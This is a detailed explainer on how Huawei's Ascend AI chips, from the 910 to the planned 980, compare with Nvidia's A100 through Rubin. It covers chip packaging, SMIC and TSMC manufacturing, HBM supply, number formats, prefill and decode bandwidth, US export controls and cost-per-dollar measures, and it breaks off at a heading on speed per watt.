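# Huawei's AI chips: how far they trail Nvidia's and how much they rely on TSMC and Samsung parts

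## What was reported in February 2026, and what an AI chip is made of

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic in neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Companies that train the largest AI models use tens of thousands of these chips at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs the main Chinese alternative, a line of chips called Ascend.

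Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, or "foundry". Huawei also used TSMC until the United States cut it off in 2020, and it now depends mainly on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. Other US rules restrict China's access to Nvidia's best chips, the machines that make such chips, and the memory that goes inside them. The quality of Huawei's chips and the number of foreign parts in them are therefore a fair test of how well China can supply itself with computing power for AI.

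### The New York Times article

On 14 February 2026 The New York Times published "How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough", by Meaghan Tobin. The Times reported that Huawei "has said" it needs almost two more years to make AI chips as good as Nvidia's current ones. The newspaper itself described Huawei's present chips as comparable to some older Nvidia models. It cited unnamed analysts as saying that the chips contain key parts from TSMC and from Samsung, the South Korean electronics company.

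These claims are not equally reliable. A company's forecast about its own products is weak evidence of when they will ship, but Huawei also admitted in this one that it is behind, which it had no obvious reason to invent. Anyone can check the comparison with older Nvidia models against published specifications once they settle which model and specification to compare. The analysts' claim is the easiest to test, because a laboratory can open a chip and examine its parts. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported one such finding, a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip, along with Huawei's denial that it had produced chips through TSMC since the US rules changed.

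The Times has also put China's spending on semiconductors at about $150 billion. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* says this may be far too low, because government-linked and private companies have invested tens of billions more.

### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or a finished package in which several dies work together. The Times was writing about packages when it referred to "key parts". Each package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the current one in February 2026, holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

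The logic dies do the calculations. A foundry prints the same circuit pattern many times on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into dies. The printing equipment limits a single die to roughly 850 square millimetres, so a designer who needs more silicon has to put several dies side by side.

Cost is another reason to keep dies small. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of dies that work) equals e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. If a factory has one defect per 10 square centimetres, about 45% of its 8-square-centimetre dies will work, compared with 67% of its 4-square-centimetre dies. Designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged units, which reduces the losses from larger dies but doesn't eliminate them.

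High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the logic dies. It consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but the manufacturer stacks the DRAM dies and connects them with vertical wires. Each stack exchanges data with the logic die over more than a thousand lines at once. HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4 are successive generations, and each moves more data per stack than the one before.

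A normal circuit board cannot carry that many wires over so short a distance. The logic dies and memory stacks therefore rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that does no computing and contains only dense copper wiring. The interposer's size limits how much logic and memory one package can hold. Assembly is delicate, and if one connection fails, the manufacturer may lose a whole package of good dies and expensive memory.

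Several companies share this work, and the division of labour differs between Nvidia and Huawei.

| Part or step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the logic die | Nvidia | Huawei, with its affiliate HiSilicon |
| Manufacture of the logic die | TSMC | TSMC for many earlier dies, increasingly SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samsung and SK Hynix; China's CXMT is starting to supply it |
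| Interposer and assembly | Mainly TSMC | Outside packaging partners |

A part "made by TSMC" can still be Huawei's own design, because a foundry manufactures what its customers design. Samsung, by contrast, designs the HBM it manufactures and sells it to many chip companies. To do without TSMC, Huawei needs a different factory and a version of its design that suits that factory's process. As a chip designer, it can do little to replace Samsung and its South Korean rival SK Hynix, because it needs another company that has learned to make HBM.

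### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" once referred to the size of a feature on the die, but they are now just labels, and two companies' 7 nm processes can differ. A better way to compare processes is by density, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up every circuit) that fit into a square millimetre. A designer can put more arithmetic units on a die of the same size when the transistors are denser, and smaller transistors generally use less power for each calculation.

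Nvidia uses TSMC's N3P process for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI puts N3P's density at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the 113 million it gives for SMIC's best process in mass production. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) reports that the 7 nm-class processors in Huawei's latest phones are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018. They are slower, less power-efficient and more expensive to produce than 5 nm and 3 nm chips.

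Much of the difference comes from lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. TSMC's newest processes use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and export controls keep the machines that produce it out of China. SMIC uses older machines with deep ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres. It prints fine patterns with them by multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into several looser ones and prints them in turn, each lined up precisely with the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error, so output falls and cost rises.

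Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think China will probably not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. This does not necessarily conflict with Huawei's estimate of two years, because Rühlig was speaking of the Chinese chip industry and Huawei of its own AI chips. A company can improve a chip while still using an old manufacturing process by adding more silicon, better memory or a better design.

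### Number formats and PFLOPS

AI chips can store numbers in several formats, usually FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. "FP" stands for floating point, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the digits and others the scale. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, eight allow 256 and four allow only 16, so the shorter formats are less precise. Neural networks tolerate lower precision better than most software does, especially once training is over, and engineers reduce the error by giving each small block of four-bit numbers a shared scaling factor.

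Chips can compute faster with short numbers because the circuits that multiply them take up less silicon and the numbers take up less memory. Designers measure this speed in floating-point operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion of these operations per second. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950, its main new chip of 2026, reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. A PFLOPS figure therefore means very little without its number format, and comparing one company's FP4 figure with another's FP8 figure can easily produce an error of a factor of two.

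Sparsity can double a figure in the same way. Some chips can skip part of the work when half of the numbers in a table are zeros in a regular pattern, and manufacturers sometimes advertise the resulting speed. Most models do not have zeros in this pattern, so the "dense" figure, which excludes sparsity, is safer to compare.

Even a dense figure is a theoretical peak that assumes every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Real programs reach only a fraction of that peak, and the fraction depends a good deal on software. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to be wider in practice than in the specifications, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its hardware busier.

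### Memory bandwidth, prefill and decode

A chip's arithmetic units need data to work on. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). Blackwell chips have 8 TB/s, about 1 TB/s from each of their eight memory stacks. Whether bandwidth or calculation speed matters more depends on the task, and a language model does two quite different tasks every time it answers a question.

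In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together. It reads each portion of the model from memory once and uses it for all of those tokens, so calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs.

In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new one. It does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

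A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, so a chip with 1 PFLOPS at FP8 could in theory process about 7,100 tokens of prompt per second. To write an answer, the same chip must read all 70 gigabytes for each token. With a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, it can do so about 57 times a second, which limits a single user to 57 tokens per second. At that rate, the arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time.

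Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users together, because reading the parameters once can produce a token for each user. The savings are limited because each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the chip has to read again for each new token and which grows as the conversation gets longer.

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that follow this division and use the same compute die. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, while the 950DT, for work such as decode, has 144 gigabytes and 4 TB/s. In the example above, the 950PR would process prompts as fast as the 950DT but could write only about 23 tokens per second for a single user. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the chip this way to save its limited HBM for the version that gains most from it. An Ascend chip may therefore be as good as an Nvidia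 chip at one stage of running a model but not at the other.

### The US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules on what companies may sell to China. It put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, after which exporters needed a licence to sell US goods to the company. Huawei could still order chips from foreign foundries. These later dates matter most for its AI chips and for their competition with Nvidia's:

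- 15 May 2020: With the measure in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the government began to require a licence for chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with certain US equipment. Foundries got 120 days to deliver work already in production. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its chief financial officer said that TSMC had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers after 14 September.
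- 7 October 2022: The rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of chipmaking tools. Their thresholds cover factories that make advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, and DRAM at 18 nm half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) or less. Chinese-owned factories face a presumption that the Bureau will refuse a licence. The controls on tools began that day and those on AI chips on 21 October.
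- 2 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added HBM. The controls also cover some HBM from outside the United States, though certain types qualify for a licence exception. For some of the new rules, companies had until 31 December to comply.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on Nvidia's H200, a chip from before Blackwell, and its equivalents. Applications to sell them to China now get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.
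- 16 November 2026: A new rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires new licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported. One aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on American chips outside China.

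## Huawei's Ascend chips, from the 910 to the planned 980

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the small 310, in 2018 and the much larger 910 in 2019. By December 2026 it had shipped five main versions for data centers and announced four more.

Most of what Huawei has disclosed about the newer chips comes from two speeches at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, presented the first detailed roadmap in September 2025 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). David Wang (Wang Tao), also a rotating chairman, revised it on 17 September 2026 in a speech that the Chinese business press covered closely, for example in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026).

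The table below gives peak speeds without sparsity. The 950PR and 950DT rows show the fastest version of each chip in Huawei's white paper on the 950 architecture. The rows for planned chips show targets, most of them from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which took them from The Register, a technology news site. Chip-to-chip bandwidth counts traffic in both directions. A dash marks a format that the chip does not support or a speed missing from the roadmap.

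| Chip | Date | Status in December 2026 | FP16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | Shipped | 0.26 | – | – | 32 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 910B | About 2023 | Shipped | 0.3–0.4 | – | – | 64 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 910C | Q1 2025 | Shipped | 0.78 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | Shipped | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
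| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Shipped | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | Planned | – | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | Planned | – | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 970 | 2028 | Planned | – | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | Planned | – | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 8 |

### The 910, 910B and 910C

When Huawei launched the 910, it rated the chip at 256 trillion FP16 operations per second, or about 0.26 PFLOPS. After 2020 the company could no longer openly order the chip from TSMC. The 910B, which reached Chinese customers around 2023, had twice the 910's memory and was 20% to 60% faster, depending on the version.

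The 910C is faster than the 910B mostly because it has a second die. Each package holds two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, and each die is roughly as fast as a 910B. Xu said a machine with 384 of the chips delivers 300 PFLOPS, which works out to 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. This must be an FP16 figure, because the 910C has no circuits for FP8.

Huawei's engineers put the link between the 910C's two dies at 540 GB/s, or 270 GB/s in each direction. Each die can read its own 64 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s, but it gets data from the other die's memory at only about a sixth of that speed. Programmers therefore tend to treat the 910C as two processors, giving each its own share of the model and keeping the traffic between them low. Nvidia's Blackwell has a 10 TB/s link between its dies, which is fast enough for software to use the pair as a single chip.

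The design still has clear advantages for Huawei, which could double the computing power in a server slot without developing a new core or waiting for a better manufacturing process. But it uses a lot of silicon, since every 910C needs two large working dies and eight stacks of memory.

### Why the 950 has less silicon

Huawei kept the two-die layout for the 950 but made the dies smaller. Epoch AI estimates that each is about 400 square millimetres, so the package has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C. Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because it now depends much more on SMIC, where large dies are harder to make without defects.

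If there were one defect per 10 square centimetres, for example, the yield formula from the previous section implies that about 51% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and 67% of 400-square-millimetre ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so overall Huawei would get a little over twice as many working dies from each wafer. A higher defect rate would favour small dies even more.

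The 950 has less silicon and therefore fewer arithmetic units than the 910C, the chip it replaces, and it is slower in FP16. The fastest 950DT reaches 0.55 PFLOPS, 30% below the 910C, and the fastest 950PR is 38% below. A 16-bit program moved unchanged from a 910C to a 950 could easily run more slowly.

Customers have to switch to lower-precision number formats to gain from the 950DT. It is about a third faster in FP8 than the 910C is in FP16, and about two and a half times as fast in FP4. Much of the generation's advertised progress therefore comes from less precise arithmetic. Switching is harder for training, and developers may need to keep parts of it in 16 bits.

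### What the new number formats add

The 950 is the first Ascend to support FP8 and several related formats. Two of them, MXFP8 and MXFP4, are industry standards in which each block of 32 numbers shares an eight-bit scaling factor. An MXFP4 number therefore takes up 4.25 bits on average. Because each block has its own factor, the format's few available values can be scaled to fit a block of very small numbers or a block of very large ones.

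HiF8 is Huawei's own eight-bit number format. Ordinary FP8 divides its bits in a fixed way between a value's digits and its scale. HiF8 varies the division, giving more digits to mid-sized values and fewer to extreme ones. Most values in a neural network are mid-sized, and the format can still represent the occasional extreme one.

Xu described HiF8 as nearly as precise as FP16 and about as efficient as FP8. Eight bits allow far fewer values than sixteen, so individual numbers can't be nearly as precise in HiF8. The claim may well hold for a model's answers, because they depend on sums of thousands of products whose rounding errors partly cancel out. The 960 will add a four-bit counterpart, HiF4.

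Shorter number formats also reduce memory traffic. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 140 GB in FP16, 70 GB in FP8 and about 35 GB in FP4. With the same 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth in each case, a 950DT could generate about 29, 57 or 114 tokens per second for one user.

Huawei changed two other things that matter to programmers. Earlier Ascends read memory in pieces of at least 512 bytes, while the 950 can read 128. A program that needed only 128 bytes from a random place in memory therefore wasted three quarters of each read. Such reads are very common in the recommendation systems of shops and video apps, which look up short entries in very large tables. The 950 also lets programmers write code as many small parallel threads, as they do on Nvidia's chips. Older Ascends were designed for work organized into long uniform blocks.

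### The prefill version and the decode version

The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute dies, and both have 2 TB/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth. In addition to prefill and decode, Xu intended the 950PR for recommendation systems and the 950DT for training. He presented the 950PR as the cheaper chip.

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. In the 70-billion-parameter example, with 8 bits per parameter, a 910C could generate about 46 tokens per second for a single user, twice as many as a 950PR. A customer who uses 910Cs to generate long answers would therefore be worse off replacing them with 950PRs, even though the 950PR is a year newer.

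A memory shortage may explain why the 950PR came out before the 950DT. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when China's own output of HBM was still extremely limited. The 950DT, which needs faster memory, came later in the year as that output grew.

Huawei sells several grades of each version. A complete 950 package has 36 core units. The white paper lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of them switched on, and the 950PR with only 32 or 28. Huawei seems to keep its best packages for the 950DT.

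As a result, the first 950 on the market fell short of the roadmap. Xu had promised that the 950PR would have 1 PFLOPS in FP8, 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, 128 GB of memory. The Atlas 350, a plug-in card that Huawei put on sale on 20 March 2026, uses the 28-unit grade. It has 0.80 PFLOPS in FP8, 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. Huawei met its date for the 950PR, but this card is about a fifth slower than promised.

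### What had shipped by December 2026

The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. There is good evidence that it arrived on time, but the exact date of the first delivery is not public.

The 950DT was in working machines by the summer. In July Huawei exhibited an Atlas 950 SuperPoD that joined 1,024 chips into one computer, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Huawei's product page lists the 950DT as the Atlas 950's processor.

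In September Wang announced that 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale. He did not specify the version, and Xu had planned SuperPoD servers with the 950PR as well, so the announcement does not show which version was in use. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei's cloud division then scheduled rentals of 950 clusters to start on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere.

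ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a cluster of 950DT chips for overseas customers started running in mid-November. It was built in southern China for 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). On 1 December the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, along with performance data from a 950DT SuperPoD that was serving its V4.1 Flash model to real users, according to the Taiwanese news summaries in 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞*. An outside company was therefore using the chip daily by then, so Huawei had met its deadline with weeks to spare.

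Some reports overstate how many 950s were in use. The summary at the top of 腾讯科技's article puts the number of deployed 950 SuperPoDs at more than 1,000. In 财经网's account of the speech, and in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), that number refers to machines with the older 910C. This is much more plausible, because Xu had already counted over 300 of the 910C machines a year earlier, whereas 1,000 Atlas 950s of the size shown in July would need about a million 950DTs. Epoch AI's median estimate of 950DT production for the whole of 2026 is only 320,000, out of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. It expects Huawei to make about 430,000 of the 910C and 750,000 of the 950PR that year.

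Xu promised a full-size Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips in one machine by the end of 2026, but the configurations on Huawei's product page have 64 or 1,024.

### The 960 and the revised roadmap

In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned to release one new generation a year and double computing speed each time. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. In April 2026, slides from Huawei (2026) still showed those dates for the 950DT and the 960.

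In September 2026, Wang split the 960 into two versions, as Huawei had done with the 950. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. He kept the 970 in 2028, without naming a quarter, and added a 980 for 2029.

Huawei appears to have set the earlier date without weakening the chip. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*, reported from the conference that the 960DT will reach 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4, the same figures Xu had promised for the 960. Its planned 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth also match the figures Forrester listed a year earlier.

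Buyers may not benefit from the full nine months, however. In the Chinese accounts, Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, which AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported as a launch. The large machines built around the 960 come later. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for the air-cooled model and the fourth for the liquid-cooled one. Xu's original date for a 960 SuperPoD was the fourth quarter of 2027, so the schedule for a complete system has moved up by one quarter at most. The planned machine has also shrunk, from up to 15,488 chips to 4,096.

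Huawei will release the 960DT, the decode and training chip, before the 960PR, reversing the order it used for the 950 versions. If it released the 950PR first because memory was scarce, it may now expect to have enough fast memory. It may also need more time for the 960PR, because that chip seems to have changed more.

### Did the 960PR's FP4 speed double?

Huawei originally planned for the 960 to reach 4 PFLOPS in FP4. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR will have double the expected FP4 performance, and ServerNews gives the new figure as 8 PFLOPS. 财经网's detailed account of Wang's speech contains no FP4 figure for the 960PR, only a general statement that performance has doubled. That could refer to the doubling from the 950 to the 960, which was always part of the plan.

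The rest of the new roadmap suggests that the 8 PFLOPS figure is not a misprint. Every chip in the 2025 roadmap was twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. In the new one, the 960PR is four times as fast, and the 970 and 980 are almost four times as fast. The 970's FP4 target has risen from 8 to 14 PFLOPS, while its FP8 target has slipped from 4 to 3.6. Huawei has apparently decided to give much more of the die to four-bit arithmetic, starting with the 960PR. The 960DT stays at 4 PFLOPS, so the two versions of the 960 probably use different dies, unlike the two 950s, whose dies are identical.

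The extra speed will help with prefill but do very little for decode. At 8 PFLOPS and 2.4 TB/s, a 960PR must perform about 3,300 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A byte holds two four-bit parameters, and each needs two operations per token, so the chip must process more than 800 tokens together. A long prompt easily supplies that many tokens, but generating an answer for one user does not.

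The doubling also applies only to models that run well in four bits. The 960PR's FP8 target is still the 2 PFLOPS that Huawei planned in 2025.

### The 970 and 980

The later targets are much less certain because improvements in the manufacturing process will contribute little to them. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's dies on the same process as the 950's. If so, Huawei will need roughly twice as much logic silicon in each package to double the speed, using either larger dies or more of them. The 970 will probably use a newer process, but one that fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area. Larger packages are also harder to assemble, and each failure will cost more.

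Wang attributed the planned gains to what Huawei calls the tau law, named after the Greek letter engineers use for a time delay. Because Huawei can't rely on smaller transistors, it aims to improve the whole system by cutting the time spent moving and processing data. The tau law is a design goal. Unlike Moore's law, which predicted the growth of transistor counts, it doesn't predict how fast chips will improve.

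Huawei plans to increase memory bandwidth faster than computing speed. Bandwidth is supposed to rise from 4 TB/s on the 950DT to 14.4 TB/s on the 970 and 38.4 TB/s on the 980, nearly a tenfold increase in about three years, while FP8 speed would rise sevenfold. Huawei also wants to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but according to Epoch AI the first Ascend to use it will not arrive until 2030, after the 980.

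## What it means for one chip to match another

Huawei's 910C has 79% of the FP16 speed of Nvidia's H100, 96% of its memory bandwidth and 160% of its memory. Depending on the job, an engineer could reasonably prefer either chip or consider them about equal. Most comparisons between Ascend and Nvidia chips have this problem, so saying that one is "as good as" another means little unless the measure is specified.

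### Nvidia's chips since 2020

Nvidia has released four generations of AI chips for data centers since 2020: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100, H200 and H20), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin. Nvidia made the H20 slower than the other Hopper chips so that it could sell it in China under US export rules. The table gives peak speeds without sparsity, and a dash marks a format that the chip does not support.

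| Chip | First shipped | FP16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 | 8 |
| B300 | Second half of 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | About 260 | About 8 |
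| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Nvidia lists the speeds of the H100 and H200 with sparsity, so the table halves them. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for a server with eight chips. The sparse FP4 total is 144 PFLOPS for both, but the dense total is 72 PFLOPS for the B200 and 108 for the B300. Rubin's headline speed of 50 PFLOPS in FP4 also assumes sparsity. Nvidia still calls its Rubin figures preliminary, although manufacturers are already shipping systems with the chip.

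The memory figures for Blackwell come from Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) and its B300 datasheet, again divided by eight. Chips with the same name can differ slightly between products. For example, the B200 in Nvidia's large rack systems has 192 GB of memory and 2.5 PFLOPS in FP16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

### The ranking changes with the yardstick

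The next table expresses two Ascend chips as a percentage of three Nvidia ones. It uses the fastest version of the 950DT.

| Yardstick | 910C against A100 | 910C against H100 | 950DT against H100 | 950DT against B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 250% | 79% | 55% | 24% |
| FP8 speed | – | – | 52% | 23% |
| FP4 speed | – | – | – | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 157% | 96% | 119% | About 50% |
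| Memory size | 160% | 160% | 180% | About 55% |

The 950DT has about half the H100's FP8 speed but a fifth more bandwidth, so either chip can win, even on the same model. Suppose one user sends a 10,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 8 bits per parameter, and gets 500 tokens back. At peak speed, the H100 would spend 0.7 seconds on the prompt and 10.4 on the answer. The 950DT would spend 1.4 and 8.8 seconds, so it would finish about a second sooner. With a 100,000-token prompt and the same length of answer, the H100 would need 17.5 seconds in total and the 950DT 22.3. (The calculation leaves out the extra work that long prompts cause, which would probably widen the gap.)

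Memory size matters mostly when many people use a chip at once. The model's parameters take up 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB on an H100 for the KV caches of all the conversations. A 950DT has 74 GB left. If each conversation needs 2 GB, the H100 can hold five and the 950DT 37, and a chip that serves more users at once gets more out of each read from memory. This is partly why Nvidia could sell the H200 as a better chip than the H100, even though the two have the same arithmetic speed.

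How the H20 compares with other chips depends on the measure. It has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Yet it has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Huawei's 910C is about five times as fast as the H20 in FP16 but has a fifth less bandwidth, so Chinese companies that mainly use chips to generate long answers had a technical reason to keep buying the slower Nvidia chip.

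Huawei's 950PR is well ahead of Nvidia's B300 on one measure, its speed in INT8, an eight-bit format for whole numbers. The 950PR can perform 0.92 quadrillion INT8 operations per second, while the B300 manages less than 0.2 quadrillion because Nvidia removed most of its INT8 circuits. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4.5 quadrillion. Few customers would choose a B300 for INT8 work, but DeepSeek did use INT8 to run its models on Huawei's 910C, which has no FP8 (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*).

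The 950DT trails Rubin on every measure in the table, by very different amounts. Rubin has twice the memory, 5.5 times the bandwidth, about 7 times the speed in FP16 and about 17 times the speed in FP8 and FP4.

### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

The US export rules use a single measure, total processing performance (TPP), to compare chips that use different formats. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's formats give different results, the rules use the highest.

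By this measure the 910C scores 12,480 and the fastest 950DT about 8,750. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, the B200 36,000, the B300 54,000 and Rubin 140,000. McGuire compared the chips at the end of 2025 and put the best US ones at about five times the best Chinese ones. The B300's score is 4.3 times the 910C's and 6.2 times the 950DT's.

A chip's TPP score stays the same if it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The score therefore roughly measures how much multiplying hardware the chip has, but it leaves out the speed that users can gain from shorter formats. The 950DT scores lower than the 910C, which McGuire treats as a decline in Huawei's best chips, although customers who can switch from FP16 to FP8 gain speed. McGuire acknowledges that TPP omits this benefit and adds that counting it would also favor Nvidia, because Blackwell supports both FP8 and FP4.

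An H100-equivalent is a similar unit that is easier to interpret. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's, or uses FP16 for both if the chip has no FP8. By this measure, a 910C equals 0.79 of an H100, a 950DT about half and Rubin 8.8. A B300 equals 2.3 H100s, but dividing its TPP by the H100's would give 3.4, because most of the speed Nvidia added to the B300 was in FP4. Two analysts using "H100-equivalents" could therefore differ by about 50% on the same Nvidia chip. Neither method counts memory.

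### Speed and bandwidth per dollar

A cheaper chip doesn't have to match an expensive one to be a good purchase. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, and compares what a dollar buys:

- FP4 speed: 13.5 PFLOPS for $40,000 is 0.34 trillion operations per second per dollar. The 950DT's 2 PFLOPS for $20,000 is 0.10, so Nvidia is ahead by a factor of 3.4.
- Memory bandwidth: 8 TB/s for $40,000 and 4 TB/s for $20,000 both come to 0.2 GB/s per dollar, a tie.

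The gap per dollar is the gap in the specification divided by the ratio of the prices. In this example, the B300 costs twice as much as the 950DT and has twice the bandwidth, so the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. But the B300's FP4 speed is almost seven times the 950DT's, so it still offers almost 3.5 times as much FP4 speed per dollar.

These results depend on the assumed prices, and Epoch AI notes that the 950DT has no authoritative price. If the 950DT cost $15,000, Huawei would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia, and Nvidia's lead in FP4 speed per dollar would shrink to 2.5 times. If it cost $30,000, Nvidia would offer 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar and about 5 times as much FP4 speed. To match the B300's FP4 speed per dollar, Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for less than $6,000.

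The threefold gap also depends on the number format. In FP8, Nvidia leads by a factor of only about 2.2 at the same prices. A Chinese company can't legally import a B300 at $40,000 or any other price, so the comparison is more useful for judging Huawei's engineering than for predicting what its customers will buy.

### Speed and energy per watt

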